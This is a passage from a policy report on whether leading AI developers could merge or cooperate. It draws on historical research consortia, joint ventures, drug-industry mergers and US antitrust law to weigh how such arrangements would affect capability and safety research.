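Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Its trustees in October were a global health specialist, a national security expert, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. Anthropic (2026) replies in effect that it wants a wide range of expertise, and that the trustees are independent of its managers and investors. Such a group may be good at judging whether the company serves the public, but would need technical help to judge an alarming test result. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the founders helped choose the first trustees.

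The trust has appointed directors and new trustees, but neither it nor Anthropic seems to have publicly reported the trust stopping a release or removing a director. The agreement that governs the trust was still not public in early October. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the stock market listing to put more pressure on the structure. A halt that cost shareholders a lot of money would seriously test it.

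### Combining the two

If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could not both appoint a majority of the new board. They might each choose three of seven directors and agree on the seventh. If each group of three voted together, the seventh director would have as much power as either group, because that director's vote would settle any disagreement between them.

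Both bodies could more easily keep a power to halt, since each can have a veto. The Foundation's committee already has a veto over releases, and the trust would need something similar. They would also need a rule for restarting. If either could order a halt but both had to agree to lift it, the halt would last as long as the more worried of the two wanted.

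## What have research consortia of competing firms achieved?

Competing firms can avoid most disputes about control by pooling only some of their research and otherwise staying separate. By the end of 1995, American firms had registered more than 575 research consortia under a 1984 law that relaxed competition rules for joint research (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998, *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*). The best-known consortia mostly helped their members catch up with a foreign rival or produce more. Joint work seems to have slowed something down in only one of the cases below, where it delayed pollution controls.

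| Case | What the firms shared | What they kept to themselves | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **VLSI project, Japan, 1976–1980** | Basic research on making chips | Chip designs and products | IBM and the Japanese government |
| **SEMATECH, US, from 1987** | Some manufacturing research, then mainly work with equipment suppliers | Their best production methods, designs and products | Japanese chip makers |
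| **Aircraft patent pool, US, 1917–1975** | Patents | Research, unpatented know-how and products | The First World War |
| **Carmakers' pollution research, US, 1950s and 1960s** | Research and patents on pollution controls | The rest of their business | Smog and Californian regulators |

### Japan's VLSI project

In the mid-1970s, Japanese computer makers expected IBM to launch a new computer built on very large-scale integrated (VLSI) chips, which hold far more components than earlier ones. Politicians in the ruling party, not the companies, proposed a joint laboratory in response, as Sakakibara (1983) describes in *From Imitation to Innovation*. The companies wanted subsidies and the freedom to act as they chose. In 1971, the government had grouped six computer makers into three pairs, but even companies in the same pair kept competing. This time, they had to share a laboratory to get the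 subsidies.

Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba took part in the project, which cost about 70 billion yen ($288 million) over four years, including about 30 billion yen in interest-free government loans. About 100 researchers, most of them on loan from the five companies, worked in a wing of NEC's research centre, after the companies had argued for half a year about where to put them.

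Choosing what to study took about a year. The companies settled on problems they all had, such as how to draw finer lines on silicon and how to make better crystals. Japan's economy ministry, METI, calls these "non-competition fields". The laboratory left out design techniques that were close to products, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*. Two other groups of laboratories, one for each set of allied companies, did the applied work. Most of the project's research took place in members' own laboratories, according to an account from the National Academies.

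The joint laboratory mixed researchers from different companies in each team. The project's managing director, a retired official called Masato Nebashi, went drinking with them so often that one participant called it "management by whisky". The researchers' own companies continued to judge their performance, so that they would not feel cut off from their employers. The project produced more than 1,000 patent applications, and 16% were for inventions by people from different companies. When the project ended, all the researchers went back to their employers, the companies divided the equipment peacefully, and IBM's Japanese subsidiary hired Nebashi.

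Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988, according to METI. The project probably contributed, but Japan's state telephone company was running its own chip projects at the same time, and nobody can know how the five companies would have done separately. Sakakibara also relied heavily on participants, who had reason to call the project a success. The case is better evidence that rivals can share a laboratory for four years than that sharing one increased Japan's market share.

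### SEMATECH and its turn to suppliers

American chip makers responded with their own consortium, SEMATECH (Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology). It took the VLSI project as its model, according to *Competition and Cooperation* (2015). Fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded it in 1987. It spent roughly $200 million a year, and the US Defense Department paid almost half because it worried about depending on foreign chips. SEMATECH could not sell chips, and its members remained free to do any research on their own.

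Each SEMATECH member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, according to Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996). A company with sales of $50 million therefore paid 2%, while one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5%. Members also lent the consortium about 220 of its 400 technical staff. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) reported that the consortium admitted only American-owned companies and planned to get six to twelve months ahead of foreign chip makers by 1993.

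SEMATECH's members had meant to develop manufacturing methods together, but they were reluctant to share the methods that gave them an advantage over one another. Ham and colleagues identify this as the main reason SEMATECH changed its plan in its second year and began to work with the companies that supply chip-making equipment. All the members bought such equipment, so they all gained when it improved. The suppliers also needed help. According to GAO (1990), the US government's audit office, the American share of world sales of equipment for printing circuits onto silicon had fallen from 71% in 1983 to 29%.

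By 1991, more than half of SEMATECH's budget was going to projects with equipment makers. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that it had strayed from its original aim. At first, suppliers had to wait a year before selling equipment they developed with SEMATECH to non-members. SEMATECH dropped that rule in late 1991 after suppliers and non-members objected, but its members could still get new equipment six to nine months early. Suppliers also worried about leaks, so most of the work moved to their own sites, and they generally kept the rights to their inventions.

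In 1992, GAO reported that SEMATECH was on schedule, but that its work would only bring American chip-making equipment level with Japan's. By then, American chip makers had stopped losing market share. Irwin and Klenow are cautious about crediting SEMATECH with this, because the dollar had fallen, the US had made a trade agreement with Japan, and memory chips, a Japanese strength, had become less important.

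The members evidently thought SEMATECH was worth paying for. Intel believed that it had saved $200 million to $300 million for about $17 million a year. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) reports that members kept paying after government funding ended in 1996, and paid more than before. SEMATECH later admitted foreign companies, which made up five of its 13 members when Flamm and Wang wrote.

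Chip makers cooperated even more widely on the move to larger wafers, the silicon discs that chips are made on. Developing the new equipment was likely to cost more than $10 billion, compared with roughly $1 billion for the previous change. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier change and found that the cost outweighed the benefit of having the equipment first. This time, 23 of the 25 largest chip makers joined one of two consortia, one in the US and one in Japan. They could cooperate easily because none of them wanted to go first, whereas the reason to consider a joint AI project is that AI developers do.

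### Whether the members did less research

Irwin and Klenow used data on 71 American firms from 1970 to 1993, including six SEMATECH members, to estimate how membership affected research spending. They compared how the share of sales spent on research changed for members and non-members, accounting for lasting differences between firms, each firm's age and past spending, and industry-wide changes. They estimated that membership cut this share by about 1.4 percentage points, from 12% to 10.6%, which reduced research spending by about $300 million a year.

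Firms can spend less on research without slowing technological progress. For example, if 14 firms each spend $14 million testing the same machine, they spend $196 million in total. If they share a single test instead, each pays $1 million, the total falls to $14 million, and they all learn just as much. Irwin and Klenow think SEMATECH mainly saved money in this way. If it had mainly persuaded firms to fund useful research that each would otherwise have left to the others, spending should have risen.

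Flamm and Wang reanalysed Irwin and Klenow's data and found serious errors. Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results, and a fall they printed as 1.04 percentage points should have been 0.01. A version of the estimate that gives larger firms more weight still showed a fall of about 1.5 points. Twelve of the 71 firms in the sample were not directly involved in making or designing chips. Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and five more years of data, but their own estimates were unstable and very imprecise. They conclude, with reservations, that SEMATECH seems to have reduced its members' spending somewhat.

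Sharing the cost of research can also lead firms to do more of it. Suppose a new product requires preliminary research costing 60 and final development costing 30, and would earn 80. A firm working alone would lose 10, so it does not start. If two firms split the preliminary research and then develop different products, each spends 30 on research and 30 on development and makes a profit of 20, so both go ahead. AI developers that shared the cost of an enormous training run might also start risky projects that none of them would have paid for alone.

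Most of the Japanese evidence also suggests that consortia speed research up. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, found that firms that often took part in government-sponsored consortia spent more on research and got more out of it. (Mariko Sakakibara, the co-author, is not the Sakakibara who described the VLSI project.)

### Which consortia worked best

A later study by the same pair, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002), covers about 145 Japanese consortia that began between 1980 and 1992. It compares members' patents in each consortium's technologies before, during and after the project with those of similar firms that had not joined. This guards against crediting a consortium with progress that was happening anyway, though governments and firms may still have picked the most promising projects. In the strictest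 comparison, taking part raised a firm's patenting by about 5%, while looser comparisons gave much larger effects.

Consortia did better when their members had similar technical expertise, which probably made it easier for them to learn from one another. They also did better when they focused on basic research. They seemed to do worse when members sold competing products, but this result disappeared in some tests. Budget size made little measurable difference, although the figures for each firm's spending were rough.

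These findings have mixed implications for AI. The leading developers have very similar expertise, so they could learn a lot from one another. But they also sell almost the same products to the same customers, and much of their research is close to those products.

The study also found signs that firms held back from their partners. Until 1990, the government usually assigned patents from joint research to the consortium rather than the firms. The members' lead in patenting shrank as a typical consortium neared its end, then grew again afterwards. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms were saving their discoveries until they could patent them themselves, though firms may also have needed time to build on what they had learned. In interviews, firms said they often ran their own parallel research on a joint technology if it looked profitable.

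An AI developer could do both more easily, because patents are public but outsiders can't see a training method that the developer doesn't mention.

### The aircraft patent pool

Firms can also share the results of past research without doing new research together. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, Wright-Martin and Curtiss held important aircraft patents. Other manufacturers feared lawsuits and high royalties, and the government needed thousands of aircraft. Congress had already set aside $1 million to acquire the patents, by compulsion if necessary.

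With the government's encouragement, the manufacturers formed an association that summer and gave one another the right to use their aircraft patents. Each member paid $200 per aircraft, most of which went to Wright-Martin and Curtiss until those two companies had received $2 million each. The members still designed their own aircraft and competed to sell them. Historians disagree about how much the patents had been holding up production, so it is hard to say how much the pool helped.

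The pool lasted for more than half a century after the war. In 1972 the Justice Department sued to end it, arguing that a company had less reason to invent something if it had to share the patent with its competitors. The association agreed to dissolve the pool in 1975.

If sharing did discourage invention, a similar pool might slow an AI race by making new capabilities less profitable. But an ordinary patent pool would do little, because AI developers protect their most valuable methods mainly by keeping them secret. Members of the aircraft pool knew what they were getting because patents are public, whereas AI developers would have to reveal their secrets before the others could judge their value.

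### How carmakers delayed pollution controls

Firms that share safety research through a consortium can also use the consortium to avoid putting that research into practice. In the 1950s, scientists traced much of Los Angeles's smog to car exhaust. American carmakers agreed to research pollution controls together through their trade association, and in 1955 they agreed to share the patents for free. This looked responsible because it would let every company use the best device.

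In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four main American carmakers, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It accused them of having agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing or installing pollution controls. According to the complaint, they had agreed that no company would announce or install a device before the others were ready to.

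The most telling evidence comes from 1964. The carmakers had told California that they could not fit exhaust controls to new cars before the 1967 models. State law would require controls sooner if the state approved at least two devices, and in June it approved four, all from independent manufacturers. Within months, the carmakers announced that they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models.

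A carmaker that adopted the technology early would have paid for equipment that few buyers wanted. It would also have shown regulators that the technology worked, and they could then have required it on every car. Each company therefore stood to lose if any of them adopted it first, and the joint programme gave them a way to prevent that.

The carmakers denied wrongdoing and settled later in 1969 without admitting any, so no trial tested the evidence. The sudden change in 1964 is hard to explain if they had been moving as fast as they could, though their defenders could say that the technology was difficult and that working together saved effort. The settlement barred the carmakers from agreeing to delay controls, restricted their exchange of confidential research and their joint statements to regulators, and made them license their existing patents for free.

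AI developers could be in the same position. Suppose one of them were able to let outsiders test each model for six months before release. If it did, governments might require the same of every developer. A consortium could instead tell governments that six months was impractical, and its members would be best placed to know. The founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would face this temptation, since they would have to meet the standards it set.

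Competition helped in California because the independent manufacturers had devices to sell. An AI consortium could preserve some of that pressure by leaving each member free to adopt stricter precautions on its own and say publicly that they work. Governments could also give independent researchers enough access to models to show which precautions are practical.

### What AI developers could share

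Japanese chip makers could share early-stage research because it was still far from a finished product. In AI, early-stage research is often what developers most want to hide, because a new training method can improve a product within months and a short description may be enough for a rival to copy it. SEMATECH's members refused to share production methods for much the same reason. A consortium of AI developers would therefore probably leave out most research on new capabilities, the work that drives the race.

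Safety research is easier to share, but some of it also improves products. For example, training models on human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop, made chatbots much more useful. The best candidates for sharing are things that every developer needs and none can sell, such as protection against the theft of model weights, or tools for checking whether a rival is keeping a promise to limit its training. Developers could follow SEMATECH's example and work on these with their suppliers, for instance by asking chip makers to build in ways to verify how customers use their chips. Using the same consortium to get faster chips, however, would speed up every developer's work.

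Sharing also has a drawback in safety testing that it did not have in chip making. When 14 chip makers separately test the same machine, most of the tests waste money. But two teams that separately look for dangers in the same AI model can each catch some that the other misses, and developers that merged the teams to save money could lose that benefit. A safety consortium should therefore share methods and results but keep some of its teams independent.

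Another difficulty is that these companies all cooperated in order to move faster. The Japanese companies feared IBM, the Americans feared Japan, and the aircraft makers had a war to supply. An American AI consortium formed out of fear of China would probably have the same aim, whatever its founders said about safety. Its members would slow down only if they feared an accident more than they feared China, or if a government insisted.

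A consortium can also prompt outsiders to form their own. SEMATECH was a response to Japan's VLSI project, and when Japan's chip industry slumped in the 1990s, its government launched what Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, calls "an armada of projects" modelled on the earlier success. A successful American AI consortium could prompt a Chinese one, and the two would race with more resources than any single company had before.

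## How have joint ventures and mergers between rivals fared?

Most joint ventures end within about ten years, usually because one partner buys the other out. Some partners plan the buyout from the start, so it isn't necessarily a failure. In a joint AI project, though, a buyout would leave one company with the shared model and much of its former rival's knowledge.

### How long joint ventures last

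In *The Instability of Joint Ventures*, Mata and Portugal (2010) followed 2,234 ventures between foreign and Portuguese owners that began between 1983 and 1999. They counted a venture as over when it closed or when one side came to own more than 90% of it. A quarter ended within a year, just over half within three years and 84% within ten. Most were small, typically with about 14 workers, so a venture between two giant companies would probably last longer.

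Large ventures do seem to last longer. According to EY's *Navigating joint ventures*, about half of some 160 ventures with a Fortune 50 parent survived for more than seven years. In *At-Will Exit in JV Agreements* (2022), the consultancy Ankura puts the median life at ten years and thinks this has barely changed for decades. Its earlier *Running for the Exits* (2020) reports a steep decline, from about 15 years for ventures formed in the late 1980s to six for those formed in the late 2000s. But that decline may be mostly an illusion, because the figures come from 172 ventures that had already ended. The sample excluded ventures that were still operating, and one formed in 2007 could have lasted at most 13 years by 2020.

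The end of a joint venture is also a poor measure of failure. *The Impact of Joint Venture Status on the Longevity of Japanese Stakes* (Hennart, Kim and Zeng, 1998) compared Japanese companies' stakes in American joint ventures with their wholly owned American subsidiaries. The companies gave up the joint venture stakes sooner, but only because they sold them more often. They were no more likely to close down a joint venture than a subsidiary.

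Bruce Kogut, who studied 92 manufacturing ventures in the United States, also distinguishes buyouts from dissolutions. In Chief Executive's *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly*, he explains that buyouts are more likely in industries with few competitors and after unexpected growth. His *Joint Ventures and the Option to Expand and Acquire* (1991) treats a venture as an option, a small investment that lets a company buy the rest if the market turns out well. Unexpectedly poor sales did not make partners more likely to dissolve a venture. Other agreements between the partners, which a break-up would have put at risk, mattered more.

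Few companies compete in frontier AI, and the industry keeps growing faster than forecast, so Kogut's findings suggest that one partner in a joint AI company would be especially likely to buy out the others. The better the company's models were, the more each partner would want to own all of it.

Joint ventures fare worse when the partners are rivals. *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation* (Park and Russo, 1996) reports that joint ventures in the electronics industry were significantly less likely to survive if the partners also competed outside them. According to a classification by McKinsey consultants Joel Bleeke and David Ernst, summarised in Health Progress' *Executive Edge* (1995), alliances between strong direct competitors tend to end in dissolution, a full merger or one partner buying the other. The ones that last are between strong companies that do different things, such as PepsiCo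 and Lipton, which sold iced tea together.

Researchers disagree about whether joint ventures become more stable with age. Partners might come to trust each other, or they might learn what they need and then leave. Mata and Portugal found that the risk of closure, or of a takeover by the foreign partner, fell for the first five or six years and then rose, which they interpreted as support for the learning explanation. Park and Russo found that the failure rate peaked in mid-life and then declined, which fits the trust explanation better. AI developers could probably learn each other's most valuable methods within months, so they might be ready to leave long before they had built much trust.

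Uncertainty may also be harder on a joint AI company than on most ventures. *Termination of related and unrelated joint ventures* (Cui and Kumar, 2011) found that when a market became less predictable, companies were more likely to end ventures in their own line of business than ventures in new ones. A venture in a new field lets a company keep an option open with a small investment, whereas one in a familiar field depends on existing skills that a sudden change can make worthless.

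### Equal or unequal shares

Bleeke and Ernst (1991) examined 49 cross-border alliances, judging success by whether an alliance met its partners' objectives. They concluded that 50-50 ownership improves decision-making, contrary to the usual advice that one partner should be in charge. Bleeke's *Collaborating to compete* reports that two thirds of the alliances between equally strong partners succeeded, while about 60% of those between unequal partners failed. The sample is small, so classifying a few alliances differently would change these percentages noticeably.

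A study with a larger sample had similar results. *Who's in Charge?* (Ankura, 2020) examined the 600 largest joint ventures formed since 1990 and found that equal ownership was the most common arrangement and that equally owned ventures lasted longer on average. But partners who already trust each other may be more willing to share control equally, so trust could explain why these ventures lasted longer.

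*Effect of equity ownership on the survival of international joint ventures* (Dhanaraj and Beamish, 2004) seems to contradict this. Among 12,984 foreign subsidiaries, those in which the parent company held a larger share were less likely to end, and those in which it held more than 80% survived about as well as wholly owned ones. However, the study measured survival, which is weak evidence of whether the smaller partner was satisfied, because one side's control can keep a venture going for decades.

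Mata and Portugal's results help to reconcile these findings. How the partners divided the shares made no clear difference to whether a venture closed, but a partner with a larger share was more likely to take over the whole venture. Equal shares would therefore suit AI developers whose main fear is that their partner will take over the venture, though decisions would be slower. *Embracing Complexity* (Piaskowska, Nadolska and Barkema, 2017) describes 50-50 ventures as particularly hard to manage because the partners have to agree on so many things.

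A joint AI project might last longer if it included a third or fourth developer. Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal (2006), in *Direct Competition, Number of Partners and the Longevity of Stakes in Joint Ventures*, argue that having more partners leads them to keep their stakes for longer if all of them are competitors, but for less time if only some are. A project that combined three AI developers might therefore be more stable than one that combined two developers and a chip maker.

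### Partners that divided the work

Individual cases show how partners shared control, which averages do not. The best-known cases come from the aircraft and car industries, where development is expensive and there are few large competitors.

| Companies | Ownership | Who was in control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GE and Snecma (CFM), 1974** | 50-50 | Each runs its own half of the work | Agreed in 2021 to continue until 2050 |
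| **European aircraft makers (Airbus), 1970** | Divided between national companies | The partners, who were also the suppliers | Became a single company in 2001 |
| **GM and Toyota (NUMMI), 1984** | 50-50 | Toyota ran the factory | GM left in 2009 |
| **Renault and Nissan, 1999** | Renault 43%, Nissan 15% without votes | Mainly Renault | Equal voting stakes in 2023 |
| **Honda and Nissan, 2024** | Never agreed | Honda was to choose most directors | Talks collapsed in February 2025 |
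| **Daimler and Chrysler, 1998** | About 58% and 42% | Daimler | Daimler sold most of Chrysler in 2007 |

CFM International is probably the most successful equal joint venture in manufacturing. GE of the United States builds the core of each engine, where the fuel burns, and Snecma of France (now part of Safran) builds the large fan at the front and the low-pressure turbine at the back. They split the revenue equally but each pays its own costs, so neither has to audit the other, and a partner that makes its half more cheaply keeps the saving.

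Dividing the engine also protected secrets. GE's core came from the engine of the B-1 bomber, and in 1972 the US government refused to let GE export the technology. The following year, Presidents Nixon and Pompidou agreed that GE would build the cores in the United States and ship them to France. The venture then received no orders until 1979, and the partners nearly gave up. They have since sold more than 30,000 of their first engine, the CFM56.

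Critch and Krueger suggest splitting a trained model between partners for the same purpose, but an AI model cannot be divided as neatly as an engine. Developers might find it easier to divide the work by task. One could train the joint model while the other tested it and decided when it was ready, and they could share the revenue equally. But the tester would have to stop training its own models and would gradually lose the ability to resume. Snecma gave up much less because it made mostly military engines and had almost no civil business.

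Airbus began with a similar division of labour, but it worked less well. French and German companies each took half of the partnership in 1970, a Spanish company joined a year later, and British Aerospace bought 20% in 1979. Each owner also supplied part of every aircraft and kept its costs secret, even from Airbus's managers. An owner could therefore gain at the others' expense by charging Airbus more for wings or fuselage sections. CFM's partners avoid this problem because their shares of the revenue are fixed.

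The French, German and Spanish partners merged in 2000 to form EADS, and Airbus became a single company the next year. British Aerospace's successor kept a 20% stake in Airbus until 2006. Even then, EADS had two chairmen and two chief executives, with one French and one German in each role. In 2006, workers assembling the A380 airliner in Toulouse found that its wiring didn't fit, partly because German and French engineers had used different versions of the same design software. The resulting delays cost billions of euros, and EADS moved to a single chairman and a single chief executive in 2007.

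Airbus grew from a loose partnership into a merged company, but this took 30 years. It was created to compete with American manufacturers, and by 2003 it was delivering more airliners than Boeing.

Joint ventures seem to succeed more often when the partners are willing to change the terms. According to Ankura, ventures that had gone through at least one major restructuring met their owners' objectives 79% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest. Part of that gap must come from ventures that failed before anyone could restructure them. Flexible terms would also carry a risk in an AI project that they don't in an airliner project, because the partners might renegotiate their safety rules along with the other terms.

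### A factory with limits on what the partners could share

In 1983, General Motors and Toyota agreed to make small cars together in Fremont, California, at a factory that GM had closed. Each owned half of the venture, New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), and Toyota chose NUMMI's chief executive. GM wanted to learn how Toyota made cars so efficiently, and Toyota wanted to find out whether its methods would work with American workers and suppliers.

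GM and Toyota were two of the largest carmakers in the world, and Kogut saw signs that their venture was a case of big companies cooperating to soften competition. The US Federal Trade Commission approved it by three votes to two, with conditions. The venture could run for no more than 12 years and make about 250,000 cars a year for GM. The partners could not exchange information about prices, costs or future models beyond what the factory needed. The commission lifted these conditions in 1993, and the venture continued until GM went bankrupt in 2009. Toyota closed the factory the following year and sold it to Tesla.

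The NUMMI factory did well. Absenteeism fell from around 20% under GM to about 2%, with many of the same workers. But GM took years to spread what it had learned there to its other factories, and Toyota overtook it in worldwide sales in 2008. NUMMI lasted a quarter of a century, and its owners competed with each other just as hard elsewhere.

A joint AI company under similar limits might last as long and have as little effect on the race. If regulators barred the partners from discussing their future models, the partners could not agree to delay them. The commission's limits protected car buyers by preserving the kind of rivalry that an AI merger is meant to end.

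### Partners that fought over control

Renault rescued Nissan from near bankruptcy in 1999 by paying about $5.4 billion for a 36.8% stake. It later raised its stake to about 43%, and Nissan bought 15% of Renault. French law stops a company from voting its shares in another company that controls it, so Nissan had no say in Renault's decisions, although the French government could vote its own 15% of Renault.

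Carlos Ghosn, whom Renault sent to Japan, cut Nissan's costs and eventually ran both companies. They shared factories, parts and purchasing, and reported savings of €5.7 billion in 2017. By then Nissan was selling 5.8 million cars a year and Renault 3.8 million, and Nissan's managers resented being the junior partner. Japanese prosecutors arrested Ghosn in November 2018 for alleged financial misconduct. He denies it and says that people at Nissan arranged his arrest to prevent a closer union with Renault. Renault proposed a merger the following spring, and Nissan turned it down.

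Renault and Nissan rebalanced their shareholdings in 2023. Each now held a 15% voting stake in the other, and Renault moved its other 28% of Nissan into a trust that would mostly not vote and would sell the shares over time. The new terms ended a long dispute but also weakened the financial link between the companies. In the hypothetical race described earlier, two companies had to swap more than a quarter of their shares before they would gain more from being careful than from rushing. At 15%, a company that rushed while its rival was careful would get 3.4 (85% of 4), compared with 3 if both were careful.

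The Renault-Nissan case also suggests that AI developers should expect their relative strength to change. Renault got its terms because Nissan was desperate in 1999, and they looked unfair once Nissan had recovered. AI developers' valuations can triple within a year, so a division of votes between them could look just as unfair within months.

Nissan was in trouble again by December 2024, when it signed a memorandum with Honda to explore combining under a new holding company. Honda, which was worth roughly five times as much, was to nominate the holding company's president and most of its directors. Nissan's plans for cutting costs fell short of what Honda wanted, so Honda proposed making Nissan a subsidiary, which it thought would allow faster decisions. Nissan refused, and the companies ended the talks on February 13, 2025, less than two months after announcing them. Nissan's chief executive,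 Makoto Uchida, soon lost his job.

Such collapses are common. EY notes that many ventures in its sample never got beyond a memorandum of understanding. Nissan's case is striking because the company chose to remain independent, despite the danger, rather than accept the security of being controlled by a rival. A struggling AI developer might well make the same choice, particularly if its leaders distrusted the buyer's approach to safety.

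Daimler and Chrysler avoided that obstacle in 1998 by calling their deal a "merger of equals". The merged company had a German and an American co-chairman, but Daimler's shareholders owned about 58% of it, and the American co-chairman, Robert Eaton, left in 2000. That year the German co-chairman, Jürgen Schrempp, told the Financial Times that he had always meant Chrysler to be a division. In 2007 Daimler sold 80% of Chrysler to a private equity firm. A developer that agreed to merge on a promise of equality would need voting rights that secured it.

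### What mergers do to research

The best evidence on how fast a combined company would do research comes from drug company mergers, as car mergers provide little. *How Mergers Affect Innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) studied mergers between competing drug companies that the European Commission had examined. It compared the merged companies with similar ones that had not merged, in case companies merge because their research is already declining. After a merger, the combined company's patenting and research spending fell substantially.

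Haucap and Stiebale estimate that research by rivals outside the mergers also fell, by more than 20% within four years. In the simple Cournot model, by contrast, outsiders expand when their competitors merge. If AI developers behaved like drug companies, a merger between two of them would slow the others too, and outsiders would be less of a problem than in the race models. But a developer that believed its rival was about to build AGI would have no alternative project to turn to, as a drug company does when it drops one disease to work on another.

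Companies sometimes buy a competitor's research to shut it down. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Cunningham, Ederer and Ma tracked more than 16,000 drug projects. Acquired projects were about 23% less likely to continue if the buyer already had a drug that would compete with them than if it had none. They estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were "killer acquisitions", made solely to prevent future competition.

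This would be harder in AI, because the buyer of a drug project gets its patent, while the researchers at an AI start-up can leave with what they know.

The evidence that mergers slow research is weaker in other industries. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, fitted a model of the computer processor market to sales data. They estimated that processors would have improved 4.2% faster if Intel had faced no competition from AMD, though customers would have paid much more. An important reason is that processors last for years, so Intel had to persuade people to replace chips they already owned, and without a competitor it could charge more for each improvement. This reason is weaker for AI, because most customers pay for access to models by the month or by use.

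*Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) studies the hard disk drive industry, where the number of manufacturers fell from about a dozen to three over 20 years. In the paper's model, the incentive to innovate rises as the number of companies increases from one to about three, then levels off. If AI works the same way, a merger that reduced five developers to four would barely slow research, and only combining nearly all of them would slow it substantially.

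A merged company can also spend less and still advance faster. Like SEMATECH's members, it could avoid paying for the same work twice, and *Duplicative Research, Mergers and Innovation* (Denicolò and Polo, 2018) points out that it could put more into the project it kept. Drug companies that merge seem mostly to have cut the number of projects they pursued. For AI, the danger depends more on how quickly the most advanced model improves than on the number of projects, and Google combined its two laboratories in 2023 to speed up that improvement.

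### Whether safety research would fall too

Competition authorities count lost research as one of the harms of a merger. Advocates of AI mergers want less, or at least slower, research into new capabilities, so the drug industry's experience is encouraging to them. But a merger that cut all research equally would also cut the work that makes AI safer.

Suppose two developers together do 90 units of capability research and 10 of safety research a year, while universities and governments do another 5 of safety research. AI becomes dangerous after 180 more units of capability research. If the developers merge, capability research falls by a third, to 60 units a year. The table shows how much safety research everyone would have finished by the time AI became dangerous.

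| | Years until AI is dangerous | Safety research done by then |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate developers** | 2 | 30 |
| **Merged, safety research cut by a third** | 3 | 35 |
| **Merged, safety research cut by half** | 3 | 30 |
| **Merged, safety research cut by three quarters** | 3 | 22.5 |

The merger helps here even if safety research falls as much as capability research, because outside researchers have an extra year to work. It does harm only if the merged company cuts its safety research by more than half. Without the outside researchers, it would do harm if the cut exceeded a third. Governments could therefore make a merger safer by funding independent safety research, as long as the researchers had access to the merged company's models.

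Nobody has measured how a merger affects safety research at an AI developer, and drug patents are a poor guide. In the race models, a single owner has more reason to prevent accidents. But it would no longer need to outdo a rival's reputation for safety, and its managers might cut one of the two safety teams to save money.

Hospitals offer a rough comparison, since their quality matters for safety and patients find it hard to judge. *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu et al., 2020) compared 246 acquired American hospitals with nearly 2,000 that had not been acquired. After acquisition, patients rated their care modestly worse, and death rates within 30 days did not clearly change. Less competition evidently made hospitals neither safer nor much more dangerous, though regulators and malpractice suits also give hospitals reasons to be careful.

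Merging developers could protect safety research by committing, in their founding agreement, to give it at least as many researchers and as much computing power as the two companies had provided between them before the merger. A fixed share of the budget would protect it less, because safety spending would shrink if the total budget did.

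## Would competition law allow it?

A court would probably start by presuming that a merger between two of the leading American developers was illegal. A research consortium limited to safety would face far fewer legal obstacles. The law is strictest about agreements between separate companies to slow down, which is what the developers discussed in 2026.

The two most relevant American statutes are the Clayton Act of 1914, which covers mergers and purchases of shares, and the Sherman Act of 1890, which covers agreements between companies that stay separate.

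### The test for a merger

Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a merger whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The government has to prove only that harm to competition is reasonably likely, not that prices will rise. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, then wait while one of them investigates. If that agency objects, it can ask a court to block the deal.

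The two agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share of the market. The index reaches 10,000 when one company has the whole market, and a merger raises it by twice the product of the merging companies' shares. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves either the index above 1,800 or the merged company with more than 30% of the market.

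Suppose six developers, A to F, have 30%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 6% and 4% of the market. The index starts at 2,202.

| Merger | Combined share | Rise in the index | Index afterwards | Presumed illegal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A and B** | 55% | 1,500 | 3,702 | Yes |
| **D and E** | 21% | 180 | 2,382 | Yes |
| **E and F** | 10% | 48 | 2,250 | No |

A merger of the two leaders would raise market concentration by 15 times the limit. Because the market is already so concentrated, A could avoid the presumption only by buying a company with less than about 1.7% of the market.

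The result depends on what counts as the market. The companies would argue for a broad one that includes Chinese open-weight models and ordinary software. If A and B had 6% and 5% of that market, their merger would raise the index by 60 and would not trigger the presumption. The government would probably propose a narrower market, such as the most capable models sold to businesses. It could also rely on direct evidence that A and B compete closely, probably from their own sales documents.

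Companies can rebut the presumption by showing that new competitors would enter, that customers would benefit from lower costs, or that one partner is about to fail and has no other buyer. In 2020 a federal court let T-Mobile and Sprint merge, although they were the third and fourth largest American mobile networks and several states had sued to stop them. The judge doubted that Sprint could remain a strong competitor alone. A struggling AI developer might win approval for a merger on similar grounds, but two thriving developers would find that hard.

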